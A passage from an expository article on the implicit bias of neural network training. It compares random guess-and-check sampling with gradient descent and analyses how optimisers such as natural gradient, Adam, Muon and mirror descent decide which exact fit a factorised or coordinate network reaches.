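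Peleg and Hein varied the width of a fully connected network, a small residual network and LeNet on image pairs from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wider networks did better when trained by SGD, but the accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, as did the probability that a random network fitted the training images. Chiang and colleagues had found that guess and check improves with width at equal loss, but Peleg and Hein showed that this depends on how one rescales the loss. When they divided the output by an estimate of its steepest slope, instead of by the product of the layers' weight norms, accuracy at equal loss fell with width.

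Depth had the opposite effect. Guess and check did worse in deeper networks, and SGD did worse or about the same, so Peleg and Hein attributed the harm to the architecture. They did not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with enough data. Their experiments used at most 32 training images because guessing takes so much computation. Random guessing labels 16 images in two classes correctly once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 images once in about 4.3 billion.

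### Wide factorisations

For matrices, the question has a partial mathematical answer. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, analysed guess and check for matrix sensing with a product of L matrices of width k, optionally with an activation between them. Fix a tolerance for the training loss and another for the error on the unobserved part of the matrix. If the activation is linear, tanh or sine, then as k grows,

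$$P(\text{small error}\mid\text{fits the data}) - P(\text{small error}) \;\to\; 0.$$

Guess and check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

A two-by-two table shows how widening the factors removes information about missing entries. If the table is the product of two factors of width 1, it has rank 1, and any three entries determine the fourth through w₂₂ = w₁₂w₂₁/w₁₁. With width k and independent Gaussian weights, scaled so that every entry of the product has variance 1, the average of w₁₁w₁₂w₂₁w₂₂ is 1/k, so the link between the entries weakens as k grows. In the limit of infinite width, the entries are independent Gaussians, as if each had its own parameter, and the observed entries carry no information about the missing ones.

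The proof requires an activation function that changes sign when its input does, as tanh and sine do. This symmetry makes the random outputs for two different columns uncorrelated. ReLU outputs are never negative, so entries in the same row remain correlated even at infinite width.

Gradient descent doesn't have this problem, because it builds up the links between entries during training. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem for two linear factors and measurements with the restricted isometry property. It shows that gradient descent from a small enough random start recovers the matrix with a probability that approaches 1 as the width k grows. The variance of the start has to be of order k^(−27/2), which is about 10⁻²⁷ at width 100 before constants. Together, the two theorems give a case where gradient descent provably beats guess and check.

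The width theorem fixes the tolerance on the training loss, so it leaves open whether guess and check would succeed with a much stricter tolerance. A result about exact fits helps here. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved that a random exact fit has zero error on new data once the number of observations reaches

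$$\dim(\text{all weight settings}) - \dim(\text{settings that compute the true function}) + 1.$$

Their theorem assumes noise-free data, random inputs with a continuous distribution, and a model that is a smooth (analytic) function of its weights. Matrix sensing with Gaussian weights in the measurements meets these conditions. For a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 and two factors of width k, we can count the dimensions by hand:

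| Width k | Random measurements that suffice |
|---|---|
| 5 | 976 |
| 50 | 4,745 |
| 100 | 7,745 |
| 150 | 9,495 |
| 195 or more | 10,001 |

At width 5, the number of measurements needed is one more than the 975 free parameters of a rank-5 matrix. At width 195, it is one more than the number of entries in the matrix, so the preference for low rank disappears. With fewer measurements at that width, the wrong fits form a set of higher dimension than the right ones, so a random exact fit is almost certainly wrong.

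This doesn't contradict the theorems for narrow teacher networks. Their error bounds grow with W at a fixed number of observations, so they don't constrain the error in the infinite-width limit that Alexander and colleagues study.

### Deep factorisations

When depth grows instead, guess and check improves. For linear activations, Alexander and colleagues drew Gaussian weights and rescaled them so that the product of the weight matrices always had norm 1. They assumed that the true matrix has rank 1 and norm 1, and that the measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property for matrices of rank 2. Under these assumptions, if a draw fits the measurements, the probability that it has a large error on the rest of the matrix is at most of order 1/L, where L is the depth.

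A product of many random matrices is nearly rank 1 because each multiplication stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound. For 5-by-5 Gaussian matrices, each additional factor multiplies the ratio σ₂/σ₁ by about 0.87 on average in the long run, so about 50 factors reduce it a thousandfold. At width 100, each factor multiplies the ratio by only about 0.995, so the same reduction takes about 1,400 factors. Depth therefore has to be large relative to width for the product to be nearly rank 1.

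If nearly all random products are close to rank 1, then nearly all the products that fit the data are too. The measurements nearly preserve the size of rank-2 matrices, so different rank-1 matrices give different measurements, and a rank-1 matrix that fits the data must be close to the true rank-1 matrix. The preference for rank 1 doesn't depend on the data, so if the true matrix had rank 5, a very deep prior would rarely produce anything like it. The theorem covers neither that case nor matrix completion.

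Alexander and colleagues checked both theorems on a 5-by-5 matrix of rank 1, which has 9 free numbers, using 15 measurements. They ran eight trials per setting with linear, tanh and Leaky ReLU activations (the last multiplies negative inputs by 0.2 instead of replacing them with zero). At depth 2, the median error of guess and check rose with width until it matched that of a random draw that ignored the measurements, whereas gradient descent had a low error at every width. At width 5, guess and check improved as the depth increased to ten, and approached the accuracy of gradient descent. Gradient descent did less well with Leaky ReLU than with linear or tanh. Ordinary ReLU was impractical because it set so many entries to zero that almost no draw fitted the measurements.

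### Wide coordinate networks

The preference for smooth functions persists at infinite width. A very wide ReLU network with random Gaussian weights computes a Gaussian random function, just as a wide linear factorisation produces a matrix of random numbers, but the network's values at neighbouring positions are strongly correlated. The variance at each frequency k is proportional to the eigenvalue of the kernel for the output weights, which falls as 1/k⁴ on a circle.

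In the earlier example, we observed the wave cos(2θ) at ten evenly spaced points. The random functions that pass through all ten points average to the minimum-norm fit for the 1/k⁴ law, which predicts 0.80 at 18°, where the true value is 0.81. If the random functions have a standard deviation of 1 before we impose the observations, those that pass through the points have a standard deviation of only about 0.09 at 18°. In a very wide linear factorisation, the missing entries would still have a standard deviation of 1 after we impose the observations.

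In this limit, smoothness comes from the architecture and its weight distribution, while low rank in a wide, shallow factorisation comes from training. Gradient descent still helps the coordinate network a little if its output starts at zero, because it converges to the smooth average instead of one of the scattered functions. The calculation also fits Peleg and Hein's finding that guess and check levels off as width increases, since the distribution of random functions approaches a fixed limit.

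### More training data

Most of these experiments used few observations. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that this was why Peleg and Hein found an advantage for SGD while Yang and colleagues, with much larger training sets, found the opposite. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* reports their study of networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, with 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes. Guess and check is infeasible for these problems, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy.

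The algorithm moves through the weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of the number of settings for each combination and favours moves towards combinations with low estimates. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination, which pushes the search elsewhere. Once the search visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. The accuracy of random sampling is then the most common test accuracy among settings with zero training error.

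These are the results for their smallest network, which has about 76,000 weights. The last column divides the error rate of random sampling by that of gradient descent:

| Data set | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
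| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The accuracy gap between gradient descent and random sampling shrank as the training set grew, and Pakman and colleagues found the same in most of their other comparisons. One exception was a deeper network on MNIST, where the gap rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. The ratio of errors is less favourable to the volume hypothesis. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The gap there shrank partly because both methods were approaching 100% accuracy.

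Random sampling also improved with width in these experiments, unlike in Peleg and Hein's. Pakman and colleagues attribute this to the particular networks and data sets. They trained their gradient-based networks using Adam and a method adapted to two-valued weights, so the comparison isn't with plain gradient descent.

### What would settle it for practical networks

A direct test would sample exact fits from a network with continuous weights and a realistic training set, and compare them with fits from well-tuned gradient descent. Brute-force sampling can't do this, because with 600 images in ten classes, random labels would all be correct about once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries. Pakman and colleagues' estimates took up to 645 hours per run for networks with about 152,000 weights. Measuring the volume around one trained solution takes less compute but isn't enough, because many small regions with similar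 test error can together have a large volume, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out.

Volume in weight space also depends on the prior over weights. Rescaling the weights so that their product has norm 1, as in the depth theorem, changes which matrices are common. A finding that good fits fill most of the weight space therefore holds for a particular distribution of weights, and a fair test would use the distribution that training starts from.

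Test accuracy on images is also an indirect measure of how a model fills gaps. For missing data, one could compare trained networks with randomly sampled networks that fit the observations exactly, using the frequencies or effective rank of their predictions at unobserved positions. This is feasible on a small scale, since a coordinate network with ten observations needs far less sampling than an image classifier. If the random fits were as smooth as the trained ones at ordinary widths, the architecture would be enough to explain the smoothness. If they were rougher, the difference would measure what gradient descent contributes.

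## Do other optimisers share the preference?

Tests of the volume hypothesis compare gradient descent with random sampling. Another way to isolate gradient descent's contribution is to keep the model and data fixed and change only the optimiser.

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most for a given distance moved, measured as the ordinary length of the change in the parameters. If we instead measure distance by the largest change in any single parameter, the best step changes every parameter by the same amount. This rule is called sign descent. On the equation x + 2y = 5, starting from (0, 0), sign descent raises x and y equally and stops at (1.67, 1.67), while gradient descent stops at (1, 2). Each method reaches the exact solution closest to the starting point under its own measure of distance.

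### Natural gradient descent

Natural gradient descent measures a step by how much it changes the model's predictions. For a factorised matrix W with squared error, let J hold the derivative of every entry of W with respect to every parameter, and let g and w list the entries of the gradient G and of W. Gradient flow moves the parameters at the rate −Jᵀg. Natural gradient flow also multiplies by the pseudo-inverse of JᵀJ, which undoes the stretching that the factorisation introduces:

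$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -(J^{\top}J)^{+}J^{\top}g, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -J(J^{\top}J)^{+}J^{\top}g = -g.$$

The matrix in front of g in the second equation is a projection onto the changes in W that small parameter changes can produce. Full-size invertible factors can produce any small change in W, so the projection leaves g unchanged. The product therefore moves exactly as a single unfactorised matrix would under gradient flow, so unobserved cells never change, whatever the depth.

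Kerekes and colleagues tested this by completing rank-5 matrices, following the set-up of Arora and colleagues. Gradient descent on two or more factors found low-rank fits from few observations. Natural gradient descent on the same factorisations did about as badly as gradient descent on a single matrix, and they found no settings that worked despite an extensive search.

Deep factorisations could also favour low rank because their random initialisation is already nearly low-rank. To test this, Kerekes and colleagues initialised each factor of a two-factor model as a product of random matrices, so that the model started like a six-factor one but trained like a two-factor one. The change had a negligible effect on the result. In shallow factorisations, then, the preference for low rank comes from how gradient descent updates the factors.

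Natural gradient descent also failed beyond matrix problems, on a classification task with 1,000 input dimensions, of which only 20 mattered. It did no better than chance, while gradient descent on a factorised model reached up to 90% accuracy with fewer examples than dimensions. Natural gradient descent improved when Kerekes and colleagues measured changes in predictions over a much larger sample of inputs, but it still fell short of gradient descent. They do not conclude that natural gradients always generalise badly.

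### Preconditioning and spectral bias

Multiplying the gradient by a matrix before each step is called preconditioning, and it can speed up the slow frequencies in a coordinate network. Let J now hold the derivatives of the outputs at the observed positions only, and multiply the gradient by (JᵀJ + cI)⁻¹, where c is a small damping constant. In the kernel regime, the error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ then shrinks at the rate

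$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + c}$$

instead of λ. With the exact eigenvalues for a wide ReLU network on a circle and c = 0.001, the wave of frequency 10 takes about twice as long to learn as the wave of frequency 1. Under gradient descent it takes 217 times as long.

In the kernel regime, this preconditioner changes the learning speeds but not the final fit. Each step is still a combination of the gradients at the observed positions, so training ends at the same minimum-norm fit. Early stopping works less well, however, because the network learns high-frequency noise almost as quickly as the signal, which leaves little time to stop in between.

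In a factorisation, preconditioning affects more than speed, because the preference for low rank depends on small components growing slowly. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, compared several optimisers on factorisations with every entry observed, assuming balanced factors whose patterns already line up with those of the target. A singular value σ with target μ then follows

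$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = -L\,\sigma^{\,1-1/L}\,z,$$

where z is the optimiser's update for that component. For gradient descent, z is itself proportional to σ^(1−1/L), which gives the familiar slow start.

K-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation to natural gradient descent, cancels the powers of σ and leaves dσ/dt = L(μ − σ). Weak components then start growing without delay, although those with stronger targets still grow faster. In practice, engineers add damping to K-FAC for numerical stability, and this restores the slow start for small enough components. At depth 4 with a damping of 0.001, that means components with singular values below about 0.01. The damping constant can therefore determine how strongly a model prefers low rank. Shampoo, which rescales each gradient using a record of earlier ones, begins like gradient descent and then lets the weak components catch up.

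### Adam

Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients, plus a small constant ε. If ε is negligible, a parameter with consistently small gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients. On x + 2y = 5, Adam therefore moves along the line x = y, as sign descent does.

Sabanayagam and Lucey analysed a simplified Adam without memory of earlier gradients:

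$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = \frac{L(\mu-\sigma)\,\sigma^{2-2/L}}{|\mu-\sigma|\,\sigma^{1-1/L}+\varepsilon}.$$

When ε dominates the denominator of Adam's update, Adam behaves like gradient descent with a rescaled step size. When the gradient dominates, Adam behaves like sign descent, and small components are no longer delayed. With a target of 1, two factors and the common setting ε = 10⁻⁸, the crossover lies near σ = 10⁻¹⁶, far below any usual starting value. Adam would stay in the gradient-descent range throughout only if ε were well above 0.4, the largest gradient this component produces.

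The formula requires each component to have its own parameters, but in a coordinate network every weight affects many frequencies at once, so rescaling the weights one by one can't give each frequency its own learning speed. In the kernel regime, a fixed rescaling matrix D would change the kernel from JJᵀ to JDJᵀ, which can still have much larger eigenvalues for low frequencies. Adam also leaves much of the spectral bias in place in experiments, since Hong and colleagues used it to train the ReLU network that had difficulty fitting the ten waves. Adam's rescaling does change which exact fit training reaches, because it changes how far each parameter moves for a given gradient.

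### Muon on a matrix with two components

Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is now used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. It sets all the non-zero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to 1 (approximately, in practice), which keeps the gradient's patterns but discards their strengths. The full method also averages gradients over time (momentum), which most of the theory leaves out.

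Suppose we fit a fully observed matrix with singular values 4 and 1 by W = PQᵀ, with both factors starting near zero. For each component, the strength of the gradient for P is the remaining error times the component's current strength in Q. Gradient flow changes P at that rate, so a component that is strong in the target and already growing pulls ahead. Muon sets the gradient's strength to 1 for both components. Each component then grows at the same constant rate in P and Q, and both singular values of W grow as t² until they reach their targets.

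The weaker component therefore finishes first, at t = 1, and the stronger one at t = 2. For gradient flow, the singular values in this table start at 10⁻⁶:

| Moment in training | Gradient flow: singular values | Effective rank | Full-batch Muon: singular values | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger component half learned | 2 and 0.00005 | 1.00 | 2 and 1 | 1.89 |
| Weaker component half learned | 4 and 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.00 |
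| End | 4 and 1 | 1.65 | 4 and 1 | 1.65 |

Gradient flow approaches the target from below in effective rank, and Muon approaches it from above.

Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, used Muon to factorise a 32-by-32 matrix whose k-th singular value was 10/k, with exact decompositions, no momentum and small random starting weights. The factors first lined up with each other and with the target, and then all the singular values grew together. They support their account of the alignment phase with simplified models and simulations rather than a full proof.

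Gradient flow and Muon both end with balanced factors, but for different reasons. Gradient flow keeps PᵀP − QᵀQ constant, while Muon keeps √(PᵀP) − √(QᵀQ) constant once the factors are aligned. If the factors start small, both differences stay near zero. Because both methods produce balanced factors, balance is not evidence that a model learned one component at a time.

### What Muon does to missing entries

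Without factorisation, gradient descent leaves unobserved cells alone, but Muon does not. Consider again the small ratings table with 4 and 2 in the top row, 2 in the lower left and one gap. If A is the remaining error in the top-left cell and B the error in each of the cells containing 2, Muon's step is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{A^2+4B^2}}\begin{pmatrix} A & 2B\\ 2B & -A\end{pmatrix}.$$

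Muon always moves the missing cell exactly opposite to the top-left one. Starting from zero with infinitely small steps, it fits the three observations and fills the missing cell with −4. The completed table has two equal singular values of 4.47, which is as far from low rank as a two-by-two matrix can be. Gradient descent on a factorised table fills the cell with 1 instead.

In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) studied this tendency towards equal singular values in unfactorised regression. They derived a condition on the measurements under which it occurs, for an idealised Muon that keeps moving among the exact fits. In their matrix-sensing experiments, Muon's solutions differed from those with the smallest nuclear norm. Gradient descent with steps of the same length did not reproduce Muon's solutions, so step length alone can't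 explain them.

Tests on factorised completion have mostly compared how well the optimisers reduce the loss. Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026), in *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*, used a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 4 with 20% of its entries observed. They tried 25 learning rates for each optimiser and ran each setting for up to 3,000 steps from three random starts. AdamW in the table is Adam with weight decay, and the condition number is the ratio of the largest non-zero singular value to the smallest:

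| Condition number | Muon | AdamW | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 25 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 625 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.036 |

All these factors had four columns, which limited the model to the right rank. When Parviz and colleagues used 100 columns on a matrix with condition number 5, every optimiser reached a loss below 10⁻¹³. Their completion loss covers only the observed entries, and full-size factors can fit those while getting the rest wrong. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether Muon or AdamW favours low rank.

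In Parviz and colleagues' experiments on fully observed matrices, tuned gradient descent reached a final loss several orders of magnitude lower than Muon's in most settings. This need not contradict the fast learning in Rhee and colleagues' experiments, because an optimiser can learn quickly and still end with a higher loss. Muon's step does not shrink as the error does, so with a constant learning rate it oscillates around the solution. Rhee and colleagues show that halving the learning rate at every step near the solution makes Muon converge. Parviz and colleagues used momentum of 0.95 and lowered the rate only when progress stalled, which may have left Muon with a higher final loss even if it learned the components quickly.

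### Small batches bring back the order

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, found that Muon learns components one after another if each step uses only a few examples. They trained two factors to reproduce a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 5 from 2,000 examples, with a learning rate of 0.01 and starting weights of scale 10⁻⁷. The five components grew in parallel when every step used all the examples, but the stronger ones came first when each step used one example. This order persisted when they added momentum or varied the learning rate.

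Noise has this effect because Muon reduces each component of the gradient to little more than its sign. If a component has a true gradient of 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the sign is right only 54% of the time and the average step is 0.08. For a true gradient of 0.2, the average step is 0.16. The average step is again proportional to the gradient, so stronger components grow faster. Heavy-tailed noise has the same effect, because even a very large error can only flip a sign.

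For strong noise whose variance is proportional to the loss, Jacobs and Burkholz derived, with time suitably rescaled,

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = \sigma^{\,1-1/L}(\mu-\sigma).$$

The power of σ is half that for gradient descent. For the matrix with singular values 4 and 1, the weaker value has reached 0.17 when the stronger is half learned, compared with 1 under full-batch Muon and 0.00005 under gradient flow. The theory predicts a much milder ordering at depth 2 than their one-example experiment showed. They suggest that real mini-batch noise, which has low rank, may account for the difference. Greater depth strengthens the ordering, and in the limit of infinite depth the power equals that of gradient descent at depth 2.

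Larger models show the same effect, but its size varies. In an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the effective rank of the matrix that compares queries with keys in the attention layers rose by about 42% across the range of batch sizes. In a language model with 162 million parameters, a fourfold larger batch raised the summed effective rank of all layers by only 0.6% at a fixed learning rate.

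### When losing the simple fits hurts

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) introduces a task that amounts to completing a matrix with missing blocks. Seven input sources each encode the numbers 1 to 4 with their own vectors, and seven output sources each have their own decoder. A shared 64-by-64 layer connects them. The correct mapping is the same for every pair of sources, but training covers only 14 of the 49 pairs. The 14 observed blocks form a connected pattern, and the correct completion has rank 4.

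SGD and Muon without momentum both reached essentially zero error on the 14 training pairs. SGD also produced the right mapping on the 35 unseen pairs and left the shared layer with an approximate rank of 4, while Muon failed on the unseen pairs and left a much higher effective rank.

This experiment also used mini-batches, but they did not restore the preference for low rank. Differences in the settings may explain the conflict with Jacobs and Burkholz, whose clearest result used one example per step and whose theory requires noise much larger than the gradient. If a batch averages away most of the noise, Muon behaves much as it does with the full batch. The structure of the noise also differs, since each example in the block task trains only one encoder and one decoder.

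In another test, a small transformer was trained to continue sequences that cycle through the numbers 1 to 8 in fixed jumps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. With SGD, it handled the unseen jump of −2 nearly as well as the jump of 2, but with full Muon, including momentum, it did poorly on −2.

Learning all patterns at once can also help. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the label, then tested on images without it. When the pixel was faint, SGD learned mainly the digit and did better than Muon. When the pixel was bright, it became the dominant pattern and SGD relied on it, while Muon did better because it learned the digit at the same time. Similarly, if a strong pattern among a table's observed entries is an artefact of which entries people chose to record, learning the strongest pattern first is the wrong preference.

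### Mirror descent

Mirror descent lets the user choose the preference. It takes a convex function R of the parameters, called the potential, and applies the gradient to the slope of R instead of to the parameters:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\nabla R(\theta) = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

If R is half the squared length, this is ordinary gradient flow. For linear models, Jacobs and Burkholz restate the known result that mirror flow, if it reaches an exact fit, ends at the one with the smallest value of

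$$R(\theta)-R(\theta_0)-\nabla R(\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where θ₀ is the start. This expression replaces "closest to the start", so choosing R chooses the fit.

To prefer a small nuclear norm, we can use the entropy potential R(X) = tr(X ln X − X) on symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues. Its slope is ln X, so from a start of αI the matrix always has the form

$$X = \alpha\exp\Big(\sum_i s_iA_i\Big),$$

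where A_i is the weight matrix of observation i and s_i its total correction. As α shrinks to zero, the quantity that mirror flow minimises is dominated by ln(1/α) times the trace, which for these matrices is the nuclear norm. The proof by Gunasekar and colleagues for factorised matrices needs the weight matrices to commute, but this argument does not.

The two methods can therefore disagree. In Li, Luo and Lyu's 4-by-4 counterexample, the observed values are 1 and 100. Mirror flow with the entropy potential approaches the completion with the smallest nuclear norm, in which no entry exceeds 100, instead of the rank-1 matrix with entries of 10,000. Mirror descent can't use rank as its potential because the potential has to be convex, and the nuclear norm is the natural substitute.

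Noisy sign descent on a factorised vector also turns out to be a mirror flow. Jacobs and Burkholz proved that with L factors and a vanishing balanced start, it minimises the sum of |θ_j|^(1+1/L) among the exact fits. On x + 2y = 5, the methods end at these points:

| Method, from a start at or near zero | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on x and y | 1 | 2 |
| Natural gradient descent, with or without factors | 1 | 2 |
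| Full-batch sign descent, with or without factors | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Noisy sign descent, two factors | 0.56 | 2.22 |
| Gradient descent, two factors | 0 | 2.5 |
| Mirror descent with the entropy potential | 0 | 2.5 |

One experiment tested the prediction on a vector of 100 numbers, five of them non-zero, using 40 observations. With 20 factors, full-batch sign descent reached a low training loss but spread its answer over many coordinates. It recovered the five non-zero values when trained on single-example batches or with artificial noise added to the full gradient. With two factors, noise gave a sparser answer than full-batch training but not the exact one, as the exponent 3/2 would suggest. In this experiment, the noise determined both which exact fit training reached and the order in which it learned the components.
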